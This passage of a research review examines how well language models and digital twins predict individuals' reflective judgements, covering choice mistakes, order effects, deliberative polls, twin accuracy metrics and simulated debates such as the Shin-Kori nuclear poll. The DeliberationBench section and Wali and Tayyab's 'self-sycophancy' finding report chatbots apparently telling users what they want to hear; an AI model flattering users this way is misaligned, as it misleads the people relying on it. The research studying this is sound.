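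Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes that people corrected, but some of these revisions could be noise. For example, one rule is that you should make the same choice whenever you face the same two lotteries. If someone who had broken it had a 15 percent chance of switching each choice at random, there would be a 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5 percent chance that they switched exactly one, making the choices match. The real figure is probably lower, because participants could see their earlier choices and could leave them alone.

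The result may hold for only some of the rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, the rule about removing an option and transitivity. Transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They found no such evidence for the other four, which include the rule that you should take a lottery with better chances at every prize level. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complex rules even when someone points them out.

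If so, a person who keeps her answer may have missed the conflict rather than considered it and stood by her choice. There is little other evidence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that try to distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

The two-argument example in the previous section is based on the assumption that the order of arguments can affect a person's conclusion. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether professional philosophers, who have spent years on cases like these, are better at resisting order effects. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

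Every participant judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In one, you save five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, you save them by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. An earlier study by the same two researchers had found that people were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad if they saw the push first.

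Participants also chose between two programmes for a disease that will otherwise kill 800 people. Half read that one programme saves 200 people for certain and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. The other half read the same options described in terms of deaths, where 600 people die for certain or there is a three-in-four chance that all 800 die. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

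The researchers told a random half of the participants to reflect, made them wait at least 15 seconds after each case, and encouraged them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Order and wording affected the philosophers' judgements as much as those of the other academics, and the reflection instructions did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion.

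This is good evidence that a short pause and a reminder to be careful do not remove order effects. It is weaker evidence about whether a week of reading or an argument with a colleague would remove them. Because the experiment compared groups who saw the cases in different orders, it can show that order shifts judgements on average, but not which people would have answered differently in the other order.

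### Discussing policy with a group or a chatbot

Deliberative polls give people much more information and many more arguments to consider, through briefings and moderated discussions. America in One Room brought together 523 Americans in 2019 to discuss policies in small groups and question experts who disagreed with each other. The proposals included a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and free tuition at public universities for students who couldn't otherwise afford it. In 2023, the Meta Community Forum used the same method for questions about how AI chatbots should behave. Its 393 American participants considered, for instance, whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations without telling the user.

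*DeliberationBench* combines results from these two events with two later America in One Room polls, one on climate and energy and one on democratic reform. Across the 65 proposals it covers, people's opinions moved closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of their answers fell by about 0.13, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31.

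The researchers then tried a different p on the same proposals. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed one of the policy topics with the model, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel with it. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

On questions where average opinion had shifted in the polls, it tended to shift in the same direction after the chatbot conversations. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern, so answering the survey twice and using a chatbot can't explain it. But opinions became more spread out after the conversations, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and by 0.10 on the Meta questions. The gap between the parties hardly changed (+0.03).

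Averages can move together while individuals end up in quite different places. Here are four invented people who rate a proposal from 0 to 10:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| After a group discussion | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| After a chatbot conversation | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

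Both procedures raise average support by half a point. But Person 1's opposition softens after she talks to the group (R(p) = 4) and doesn't change after she talks to the chatbot (R(p) = 2). A forecast could get both averages right and still be wrong about her.

The real differences are much smaller, and the evidence that chatbots make people's views diverge is weak. The increase in spread after the policy conversations did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may come from answering the survey twice. The evidence is clearer that the conversations did not reproduce the narrowing between the parties. The procedure may not fully explain that difference, because the polls took place two to six years before the paper and used random samples, while the chatbot study recruited participants through an online platform. A cleaner test would randomly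 assign people from one sample to a group or a chatbot.

Still, there are good reasons to expect the two procedures to differ. In a group, people hear from those who disagree with them. *DeliberationBench* suggests that chatbots may instead tell users what they want to hear, though the study didn't test this. The choice of chatbot seems to matter less, because the six models had very similar effects on people's views.

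### Which judgements move

The largest changes described so far were among people who had lacked a fact directly relevant to their choice. The CPR patients are the clearest example.

People may also change their answers more on subjects they haven't considered before. After the policy conversations in *DeliberationBench*, participants' answers differed from their earlier ones by an average of 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots and 0.94 on those about American politics. Presumably few participants already had a settled view on how predictable a chatbot should be. But these figures include random variation in people's answers, which is probably larger on unfamiliar subjects, so reflection may explain only part of the gap.

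*DeliberationBench* cites research on the 2019 poll by James Fishkin, who developed the method, and colleagues. That research links the narrowing of disagreement on politically divisive subjects to complex policy questions rather than symbolic ones tied to people's identities. A briefing can explain the details of a tax proposal, but someone's position on a symbolic issue may depend very little on such details.

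Moral convictions can also be hard to shift. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, note that attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge when people see them as moral. This is compatible with people's wavering over dilemmas, because a dilemma sets two convictions against each other. A person can be sure that killing is wrong and that saving five lives matters, and still be unsure which should take priority. Her answer may then change from week to week without any new argument. If so, the best forecast of her answer is a probability, and there is little evidence that brief reflection would change that probability much.

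## How well can a model predict an individual's judgements?

Few researchers have tried to predict people's considered answers directly. Ought made an early attempt with researchers at Oxford and Stanford, in a project on slow judgements. On the project's data-collection site, Ought described the goal as systems that "predict human preferences after deliberation". Most later work has tried to predict people's first answers instead, using far more information about each person.

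### Predicting slow answers from quick ones

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, asked volunteers how likely various statements were to be true. Some statements compared quantities, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and volunteers had to work these out in their heads. Others were claims by American politicians, which volunteers could check online. They gave a first probability after 15 seconds for a comparison or 30 seconds for a political claim, and could then revise it twice. The last revision, the slow judgement, came after up to about four minutes for a comparison and eight for a political claim.

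The algorithms had to predict slow judgements that the researchers had held back. Because slow judgements take a lot of people's time, the researchers also tested the algorithms with very few of them. In the hardest test, the training data included slow judgements for only 3 percent of person-question pairs. The researchers also removed the person's own quick judgement for four out of five of the answers to be predicted, so the algorithms mostly had to rely on that person's other answers and on other people's judgements.

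The score was the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's slow judgement. On the political claims, predicting 50 percent every time gave an error of 0.137. The best algorithm cut this to 0.123 with all the slow judgements in the training data, and to 0.127 in the harshest test. On the comparisons, the error fell further, from 0.138 to 0.098 and 0.112 respectively. But the algorithm that did best in most of the tests pooled everyone's answers to a question and estimated how they would change with time. It used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person, so it could not distinguish one participant from another.

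Evans and colleagues mainly blame their data. The extra minutes changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, and they could not separate real differences between participants from noise. The average participant judged only 13 comparisons or 6 political claims. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms also learned little from the wording. Today's language models could interpret the questions much more easily, but that would not fix the other problems.

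Knowing the facts would not have been enough either. A predictor that always gave the true answer with full confidence had an error of 0.242 on the political claims, much worse than always predicting 50 percent. People were still often unsure or wrong after eight minutes, so a model that predicts R(p) has to predict the mistakes that remain after p.

### Building and scoring a digital twin

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and co-authors built agents from the two-hour interviews mentioned earlier and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running opinion survey. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents matched participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 86 percent for agents that had both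 interviews and survey answers, and 74 percent for agents that had only demographic details. The interviews and survey answers therefore added only 12 percentage points.

Park and co-authors did not make their data public, so Toubia and colleagues collected a dataset that anyone could use. They built and tested their twins in four steps:

1. Over three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They also completed 17 test tasks: 16 classic experiments on judgement and a survey asking whether they would buy various products.
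2. The researchers turned each person's record into text, leaving out the 17 tasks, and had GPT-4.1-mini answer the tasks as that person.
3. They compared the twin's answers with the person's.
4. In a fourth session, two to four weeks after the original tasks, participants repeated them. This gave the test-retest consistency.

On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if it matches the person and 0 if it doesn't. For numerical answers, the score is

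accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 4, the twin scores 1 − 2/6, or 67 percent, even though it gave a neutral answer for someone with a clear opinion.

On this measure, the twins' average accuracy was 71.72 percent, compared with a test-retest consistency of 81.72 percent. Random answers scored 59.17 percent. The researchers also tried other models, shorter summaries, reasoning before answering and fine-tuning, but every version scored between about 68 and 72 percent.

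### What normalised accuracy hides

Normalised accuracy is a model's accuracy divided by people's test-retest consistency. For these twins it is 71.72/81.72, or about 88 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, because a model should not be penalised for failing to match an answer that the person would not repeat. But random guessing, which is 59.17 percent accurate on the same tasks, would have a normalised accuracy of 72 percent. The twins' accuracy was (71.72 − 59.17)/(81.72 − 59.17), or 56 percent, of the way from random guessing to human consistency.

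Random guessing is also easy to beat without any information about individuals. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 20 answer no. When they are asked again two weeks later, eight people switch in each direction, so test-retest consistency is 84 percent. A model that predicts yes for everyone is 80 percent accurate, and its normalised accuracy is 80/84, or 95 percent, even though it is wrong about all 20 people who said no.

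A second model might correctly predict 68 of the 80 yes answers and 12 of the 20 no answers. Its normalised accuracy would also be 95 percent, but it would identify more than half of the people who disagree with the majority, which makes a large difference for a surrogate or a voting system.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100 percent. If people give their usual answer 90 percent of the time, their answers in two sessions match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 110 percent.

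### Telling one person from another

A more demanding test is whether people whose twins give higher answers also give higher answers themselves. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports this test on the Twin-2K-500 data with six newer or different models. Average accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, much as before. But on individual questions, the correlation between twins and people was mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks it was no better than chance.

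The correlations were much higher when Zhang and Ma compared each person's whole set of answers on a task with her twin's. This may only show that the twins capture what most people think, rather than how individuals differ. If nearly everyone rates cycling as safer than motorcycling, a twin that does the same will resemble almost anyone.

Wang and colleagues looked at 12 of the experiments, in which participants saw one of two versions of a question. To find out whether the twins could predict individual differences, they subtracted the average answer for each version and correlated what was left:

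ρ = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T]),

where Y is the person's answer, Ŷ is the twin's, and T is the version they saw. The median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, describing the options as losses instead of gains shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94. So the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but among people who saw the same version, the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, and there the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

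Weak correlations limit what twins can contribute to a survey. A researcher can ask some people, use twins to predict the rest, and correct the twins' average error using the people she asked. Even with unlimited predictions, this reduces the variance of her estimate by at most about the squared correlation, ρ². A correlation of 0.26 gives a reduction of about 7 percent, which is roughly as useful as recruiting 7 percent more people. Twins could make up for a 10 percent shortfall in recruitment only if ρ² exceeded 0.10, which requires a correlation of about 0.32, and none of the 12 experiments reached that level.

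This may be a hard test, because a personality questionnaire offers few clues to how someone will answer a puzzle about lotteries. Noise also lowers the correlations, since no model can reliably predict an answer that changes at random. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Knowing a respondent's party should help a model much more here. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six models tested, at only 0.22. Qwen3.8-27B had a lower correlation, 0.19, but came closer to the human averages.

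The relevance of the information seems to matter more than its quantity. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, twins built from closely related answers did nearly as well as twins built from the full record, and both did better than twins built from demographics alone. If the same is true of medical choices, a few questions about independence and about relying on machines might be more useful than hundreds about shopping and general knowledge.

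### Why predictions vary less than people

Twins also tend to resemble each other more than people do. In one of the Twin-2K-500 experiments, participants were asked whether they would take a vaccine with a 5 percent chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10 percent chance of killing them. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of the twins did. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2 and 9.4 percent for five other models. They also found that twins' answers tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones.

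Even good predictions can produce some of this compression. Suppose 100 people have identical records, and 70 of them would accept the vaccine. The best single guess for each person is that she would accept, and it is right for 70 of them. That is fine for predicting one person's answer, but counting the guesses as votes would turn a 70–30 split into 100–0.

Cautious guessing doesn't explain every case. In another experiment, people estimated the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which influenced their estimates. But 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. GPT-4.1-mini had learned the number in training and used it despite the persona, though many of the real people didn't know it.

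One remedy is to ask the model how people's answers are distributed, instead of asking it to answer as a person. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked models to estimate the mean and standard deviation of people's moral judgements, then generated a distribution of answers from these estimates. In another version, they asked models what share of people would choose each answer. They compared both methods with the common practice of asking a model the same question repeatedly and treating its replies as a sample of people's answers.

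The researchers used 144 moral scenarios, which 727 Americans rated from −4 to 4, and 38 questions about family and gender from a survey of 32 countries. Asking a model directly for the standard deviation of people's answers and the share of people giving each answer captured the range of human answers better than the common methods. The shares can also show more than a mean and standard deviation, since a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.6 could describe either answers spread evenly from −4 to 4 or two opposed groups clustered around −2.5 and 2.5.

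The models' confidence in their moral ratings was a poor guide to their errors, but the models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree. A designer could use estimates of disagreement to decide when to ask people rather than rely on a prediction. But even if she knew that 30 percent of people would object to something, she would not know which people.

### Choosing between whole lives

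In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-5.4 to choose between the same pairs of life stories. Each story described someone's work, family, income, interests and death in three to five paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, who said which life they would prefer for themselves.

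Two people who saw the same pair of stories made the same choice 61 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues report correlations that imply GPT-5.4 matched a given person's choice about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately, and 68 percent when it reasoned first. The model was therefore a better predictor of a person's choice than another person's choice was. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74 percent of the time.

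The model had an advantage because its answers were less noisy. To separate noise from real disagreement, the researchers assumed that people sometimes follow their true preference and otherwise choose at random. They estimated that people choose at random 30 percent of the time. Without this noise, an average of 80 percent of people would prefer the same life in a pair. GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned, though both estimates are imprecise.

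These figures also imply a limit on how much knowledge of individuals could improve predictions. Someone who chooses at random 30 percent of the time will still follow her true preference in 0.70 + 0.30 × ½ = 85 percent of choices. Predictions based on each person's true preference would therefore be right 85 percent of the time, while predictions based only on the majority's preference would be right about 0.80 × 85 + 0.20 × 15 = 71 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's accuracy of 66 to 68 percent is below 71 percent, so it could have come entirely from knowledge of the majority.

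Telling the model more about each respondent did not meaningfully improve its predictions. The researchers tried adding age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then answers to eight questions about subjects such as money, longevity and risk. They say they cannot establish that the model reveals the preferences of specific individuals.

Abdel Haq and colleagues make a stronger case about typical preferences that people find hard to state, such as how much income they would give up for another year of life. Wages offer some evidence, because dangerous jobs often pay more, but those jobs differ in other ways and attract unusual people. Survey respondents struggle to judge small changes in risk, and people who think life is priceless may still forget to wear a seatbelt. The researchers suggest that novels, obituaries and online discussions of regret contain many implicit judgements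 about which lives are worth wanting, and that a language model may learn from them how people make such trade-offs.

The researchers ran the model before publishing the human results, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers from them. They estimated the value of each of 28 basic life stories in terms of income. GPT-5.4's immediate choices implied values close to those implied by people's choices (R² = 0.84). Its values for longevity and hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human ones. When it reasoned first, it predicted people's choices slightly better but estimated these values less well. The order of the stories also affected its immediate choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

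This is good evidence that a model can recover some typical trade-offs without a published answer to copy. But the researchers acknowledge they cannot yet tell whether it recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. Comparing its answers with human choices cannot settle this, because those choices may reflect the same biases.

### From averages to one person

Suppose 200 patients are deciding whether they want CPR, and 60 of the 100 patients under 75 want it, compared with 20 of the 100 older patients. A model given only the overall share, 80 out of 200, does best by predicting "no" for everyone, which is right for 120 patients. A model given the share in each age group does best by predicting "yes" for the younger patients and "no" for the older ones, which is right for 140. The other 60 patients disagree with most of their age group, so better estimates of the group shares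 won't identify them.

An average can be right when the individual predictions are wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling a set of predictions among people doesn't change the overall result. If a model predicted 80 "yes" answers but assigned them to the 200 patients at random, it would get the total right. But on average it would be right about only 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the patients, compared with 60 percent if it predicted "no" for everyone.

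Correcting the totals can even make individual predictions worse. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers so that their distribution matched people's, the correlations with individuals fell. A city that wants to know how many residents support a new park may accept less accurate individual predictions, but a surrogate deciding for one patient shouldn't. A high score on totals gives her little reason to trust the prediction about that patient.

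### Did the studies predict E or R?

| Study | What the researchers scored predictions against | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Probabilities given after up to about four or eight minutes | R(p), on factual questions |
| Park and co-authors | Answers to an opinion survey | E |
| Toubia and colleagues | First answers to experiments and a product survey | E |
| Zhang and Ma | Mainly the same experiments, a survey from the COVID-19 pandemic and personality questionnaires | E |
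| Wang and colleagues | Answers to the same experiments and ratings of political parties | E |
| Dillion and colleagues | The spread of moral judgements in a population | E |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | Choices between life stories, typically made in about two minutes | E |

Test-retest consistency does not turn these first answers into reflective ones. Participants received no briefing between sessions, so it measures how stable E is.

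A twin that predicts E badly could still predict R well. In one experiment, the best strategy was always to choose the likelier outcome. All the twins used it, but only about 30 percent of people did. If the other people would have changed their strategy after an explanation, some of the twins' errors about E were correct predictions of R(p). Toubia and colleagues raise a similar possibility by asking whether twins should count as "improved" humans.

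But the researchers did not explain the tasks and ask people again, so we don't know whether people would have changed their answers. Bayle and colleagues' work on choice mistakes suggests that people may stand by choices that break a standard rule. Some differences between the twins and people also don't come from mistakes in reasoning. For example, about 45 percent of participants supported increased deportations, while 74 percent of the twins opposed them. To call the twins' view the reflective one, we would need evidence that the participants would come to share it.

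Evans and colleagues planned a test that would have come closer to answering this question. They asked machine learning researchers how useful particular papers were for their own work. A careful answer depends on the researcher's aims as well as the facts. Too few volunteers took part, so the study didn't collect enough data.

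## Can a model simulate a person's reflection?

There are two ways to predict R(p). In endpoint prediction, a model takes facts about a person and directly outputs the answer she would give after p. Evans and colleagues did this when they trained algorithms on slow judgements. Process simulation takes a persona or digital twin through the steps of p, such as a briefing and a discussion, and records its answer at the end.

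Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients would still want CPR after a doctor explains the odds. For endpoint prediction, it could collect records of which patients changed their minds after that conversation. If the doctors replaced the conversation with a video, the hospital would need new records. A simulation doesn't need them, because the hospital can put the doctor's words or the video's script into the prompt. It can also try the arguments one at a time to see which ones change the answer.

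This works only if the persona responds to each step roughly as the patient would, and a correct final answer doesn't prove that it does. If 60 of 100 people favour a policy both before and after a discussion, a model that ignores the discussion will still get the final total right. A better test is to remove a step that ought to matter and see whether the result changes.

### Korean personas before any discussion

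*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on six language models, including GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude-Haiku-5.5. It began with 640 personas of Korean adults, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys, such as whether the government should support families through tax benefits or cash.

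GPT-6-sol's personas missed the survey results by 31 percentage points on average, and the other models' average errors were between 23 and 31 points. Only 11 percent of GPT-6-sol's personas preferred tax benefits, compared with 56 percent of the public. The personas were also poor at predicting which groups would be more supportive. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, GPT-6-sol's personas got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties.

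Longer persona descriptions didn't help much. GPT-6-sol's error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with a full written background. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* cites a similar 2026 finding that digital twins with extensive survey data were no more accurate than personas with demographics alone.

The personas were also too alike. On three questions with eight or nine options, two survey respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4 to 8 percent of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas matched on the same traits did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. This is a poor starting point for a simulated discussion, since people learn from a group partly because its members differ.

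### Debates and monologues

Jang and colleagues then put the agents into groups of six, usually with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole transcript and spoke once. After each round, the researchers asked each agent privately which side it was closer to. Depending on the model, 41 to 50 percent of agents had changed sides by the end.

The transcripts looked like real discussions. Two other language models judged that about 94 percent of GPT-6-sol's turns in the last round responded to a specific earlier point. But in a control called the sealed monologue, where the same agents spoke three times and saw only their own earlier turns, 39 to 44 percent changed sides.

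The debates and monologues also led to nearly the same final opinions. When GPT-6-sol's agents debated whether to put the environment or economic growth first, groups that started evenly split ended with an average of 5.7 out of 6 agents favoring the environment. The monologues produced the same average. Across all questions, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group for five of the six models. It may have been slightly larger for Qwen-3.8-flash.

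Repeating the survey without any speaking changed only 16 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to an even split. So most of the movement seems to come from agents producing their own arguments, with a small addition from other agents' arguments. In individual groups, GPT-6-sol's debates differed from its monologues by about 0.3 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Most of this extra difference came from the one question that closely divided its personas, whether to protect the environment through penalties or voluntary efforts.

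The control shows that the exchange between participants can contribute very little to a simulated debate, even one full of replies and changes of mind. It doesn't show that the agents changed their views too much, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone, and the researchers did not ask any people to produce monologues.

A small change to the prompt affected agents' answers far more than the other agents did. When the researchers added one line reminding each agent of its own survey answer, the share changing sides fell from 48 percent to zero for GPT-6-sol, and to between 1 and 15 percent for the other models. Including the reminder seems reasonable, since real participants usually remember their earlier views. But it means that whether the simulated public changes its mind depends largely on whether the designer includes that line.

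An older experiment found a similar problem with much weaker models. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The agents came to agree with whichever statement was under discussion, whether it said the ship is the same or different.

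### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017, a South Korean committee held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, 57.0 percent of panel members who chose a side favoured resuming. That share rose to 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and was 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation.

These stable percentages leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8 percent of the panel to 3.3 percent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent.

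To simulate the poll, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of real respondents to the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent's persona gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The same agents also did the monologue version. The table shows the percentage of those who chose a side who favoured resuming.

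| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

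All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whether or not the agents debated. The results of the debates differed from the panel's final result by 10 to 29 points. A prediction that the panel's first result would not change would have been off by 2.2 points.

The size of a change isn't enough to judge a simulation. DeepSeek-V4.1's simulated support for resuming rose by 1.9 points between the first and last surveys, almost the same as the panel's 2.2, but it was more than 28 points too low both times.

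When the researchers asked directly, without a persona, all six models gave the correct answer, that the panel had recommended resuming, so they did have information about the outcome. When the simulation used a fictional name for the plant, three models moved further from the real result, and none moved more than 2 points closer.

Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought every model closer, with final results between 43 and 54 percent. But the improvement came mostly from copying. After reading the summaries, some agents took a different side from the one the researchers then assigned them, and 88 to 100 percent of these agents ended on the assigned side. The simulation improved because it contained more of E, so we can infer little from the improvement about how well it simulated p.

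### The same argument under different labels

To find out why the agents influenced each other so little, the researchers gave each one an argument against its current side and varied only the label showing who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 18 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert, 75 percent when it had no label, and 93 percent when it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn.

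The other models varied, but in all six the argument was less effective when attributed to another participant than when unlabeled. In five of the six, it was also less effective when attributed to another participant than to an expert.

This may help explain the monologues. If an agent bases its position on what it appears to have said last, its own speeches can change that position, and a reminder of its first answer can keep it from changing. In a separate test, many more agents changed sides when the researchers hid the agents' own turns from them before asking for their view. Jang and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the agents are persuading themselves, trying to be consistent or treating a stated position as an instruction.

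People also weigh the same argument differently depending on who makes it, and the researchers did not repeat the test with people. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why the simulated debates resembled monologues than for measuring how far the agents were from human behaviour.

### Was the Korean test fair?

The simulated deliberation was much less extensive than the real one. The panel had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions, moderators and three days together, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns. The researchers wrote the summaries themselves and did not test them on people, so the summaries may be partly responsible for the fall in support for resuming that five of the models showed after reading them.

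But a thin p can't explain why support ranged from 29 to 89 percent before the agents had read anything. The personas were also thin, with five facts each. Those facts were informative, since the models correctly identified the more supportive of two groups in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But the models' estimates of support within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether any agent's answers changed when its real counterpart's did. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them much worse at simulating reflection.

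### An American briefing and the other party

Wali and Tayyab used data from America in One Room that include each participant's answers before and after deliberation. They built personas for 526 participants and had a model answer as each one, with and without the briefing materials. The most striking results came from five statements about the other party's supporters, such as "They don't know enough." People rated their agreement from 0 to 10, and higher scores usually meant more hostility.

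| | Average change after deliberation or briefing |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

People became less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. DeepSeek's personas hardly changed, and the other three models' personas became less hostile by five to seven times as much as people did.

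The size of the overshoot is doubtful, because one of the five statements is charitable. It says that the other side has good reasons for its views, though there are better ones against them. Human agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which is a fall in hostility, but the average counts it as a rise. With that item reversed, the human change is

(−0.01 − 0.30 − 1.41 − 1.01 − 0.35) / 5 = −0.62.

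The same correction gives +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but Gemini now overshoots by a factor of about two instead of six and a half. The ratios for Claude and Llama would probably shrink too, because the human change they are compared with is about three times as large.

The briefing also may not explain the whole change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced it with encyclopedia articles on subjects like chess and the history of pasta, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Apparently almost any text before the question can shift the answer. On the original scoring, subtracting this shift leaves an effect of +1.25 for GPT-5.1's briefing and −0.61 for Gemini's.

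The wording of the questions also affected the results. The original statements referred to "those people". When the researchers named the opposing party instead, and left out independents, GPT-5.1's change was +0.24 and Gemini's was −0.34. When they named the persona's own party, GPT-5.1's personas became less critical of it (−1.09) and Gemini's more critical (+0.42).

Wali and Tayyab think the models are falling back on stereotypes of partisans instead of responding to the briefing, and they call this self-sycophancy. This would help explain why GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on four of the five statements about the other party but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. They acknowledge that they can't establish what is happening inside a model from its answers alone.

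The averages also hide most of the change in individuals' answers. On the statements about the other party, people's answers changed by an average of 2.09 points in either direction, ten times the reported net change. Some of this is noise, but when a participant and her GPT-5.1 persona both changed their answer to a statement, the persona moved in the opposite direction about 53 percent of the time, roughly what chance would produce.

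### Different procedures and older models

Wali and Tayyab describe the human and model interventions as identical, but they acknowledge as a limitation that people did more than read the briefing. The personas had only the briefing in the main test, while participants also took part in group discussions and heard competing experts in plenary sessions. The briefing alone might have changed participants' views differently.

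In an exploratory test, Wali and Tayyab added comments from other simulated participants. GPT-5.1's result moved closer to the human one, from +0.50 to +0.17, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times on the original scoring. Making the simulated procedure more like the real one does not reliably make its results more accurate.

The researchers ran these models in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones have since replaced all five. They turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning and had it answer with only a number. When they let Gemini reason first, none of its answers moved in the wrong direction on average, but it still overshot by a factor of 5.7 on the original scoring.

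The Korean tests ran between August and October 2026 on mostly newer models, so the models' age alone is unlikely to explain the failures. But those models also answered without reasoning first. Neither study shows how well a current model would do if it had a detailed record of a person and could think at length about how she would respond.

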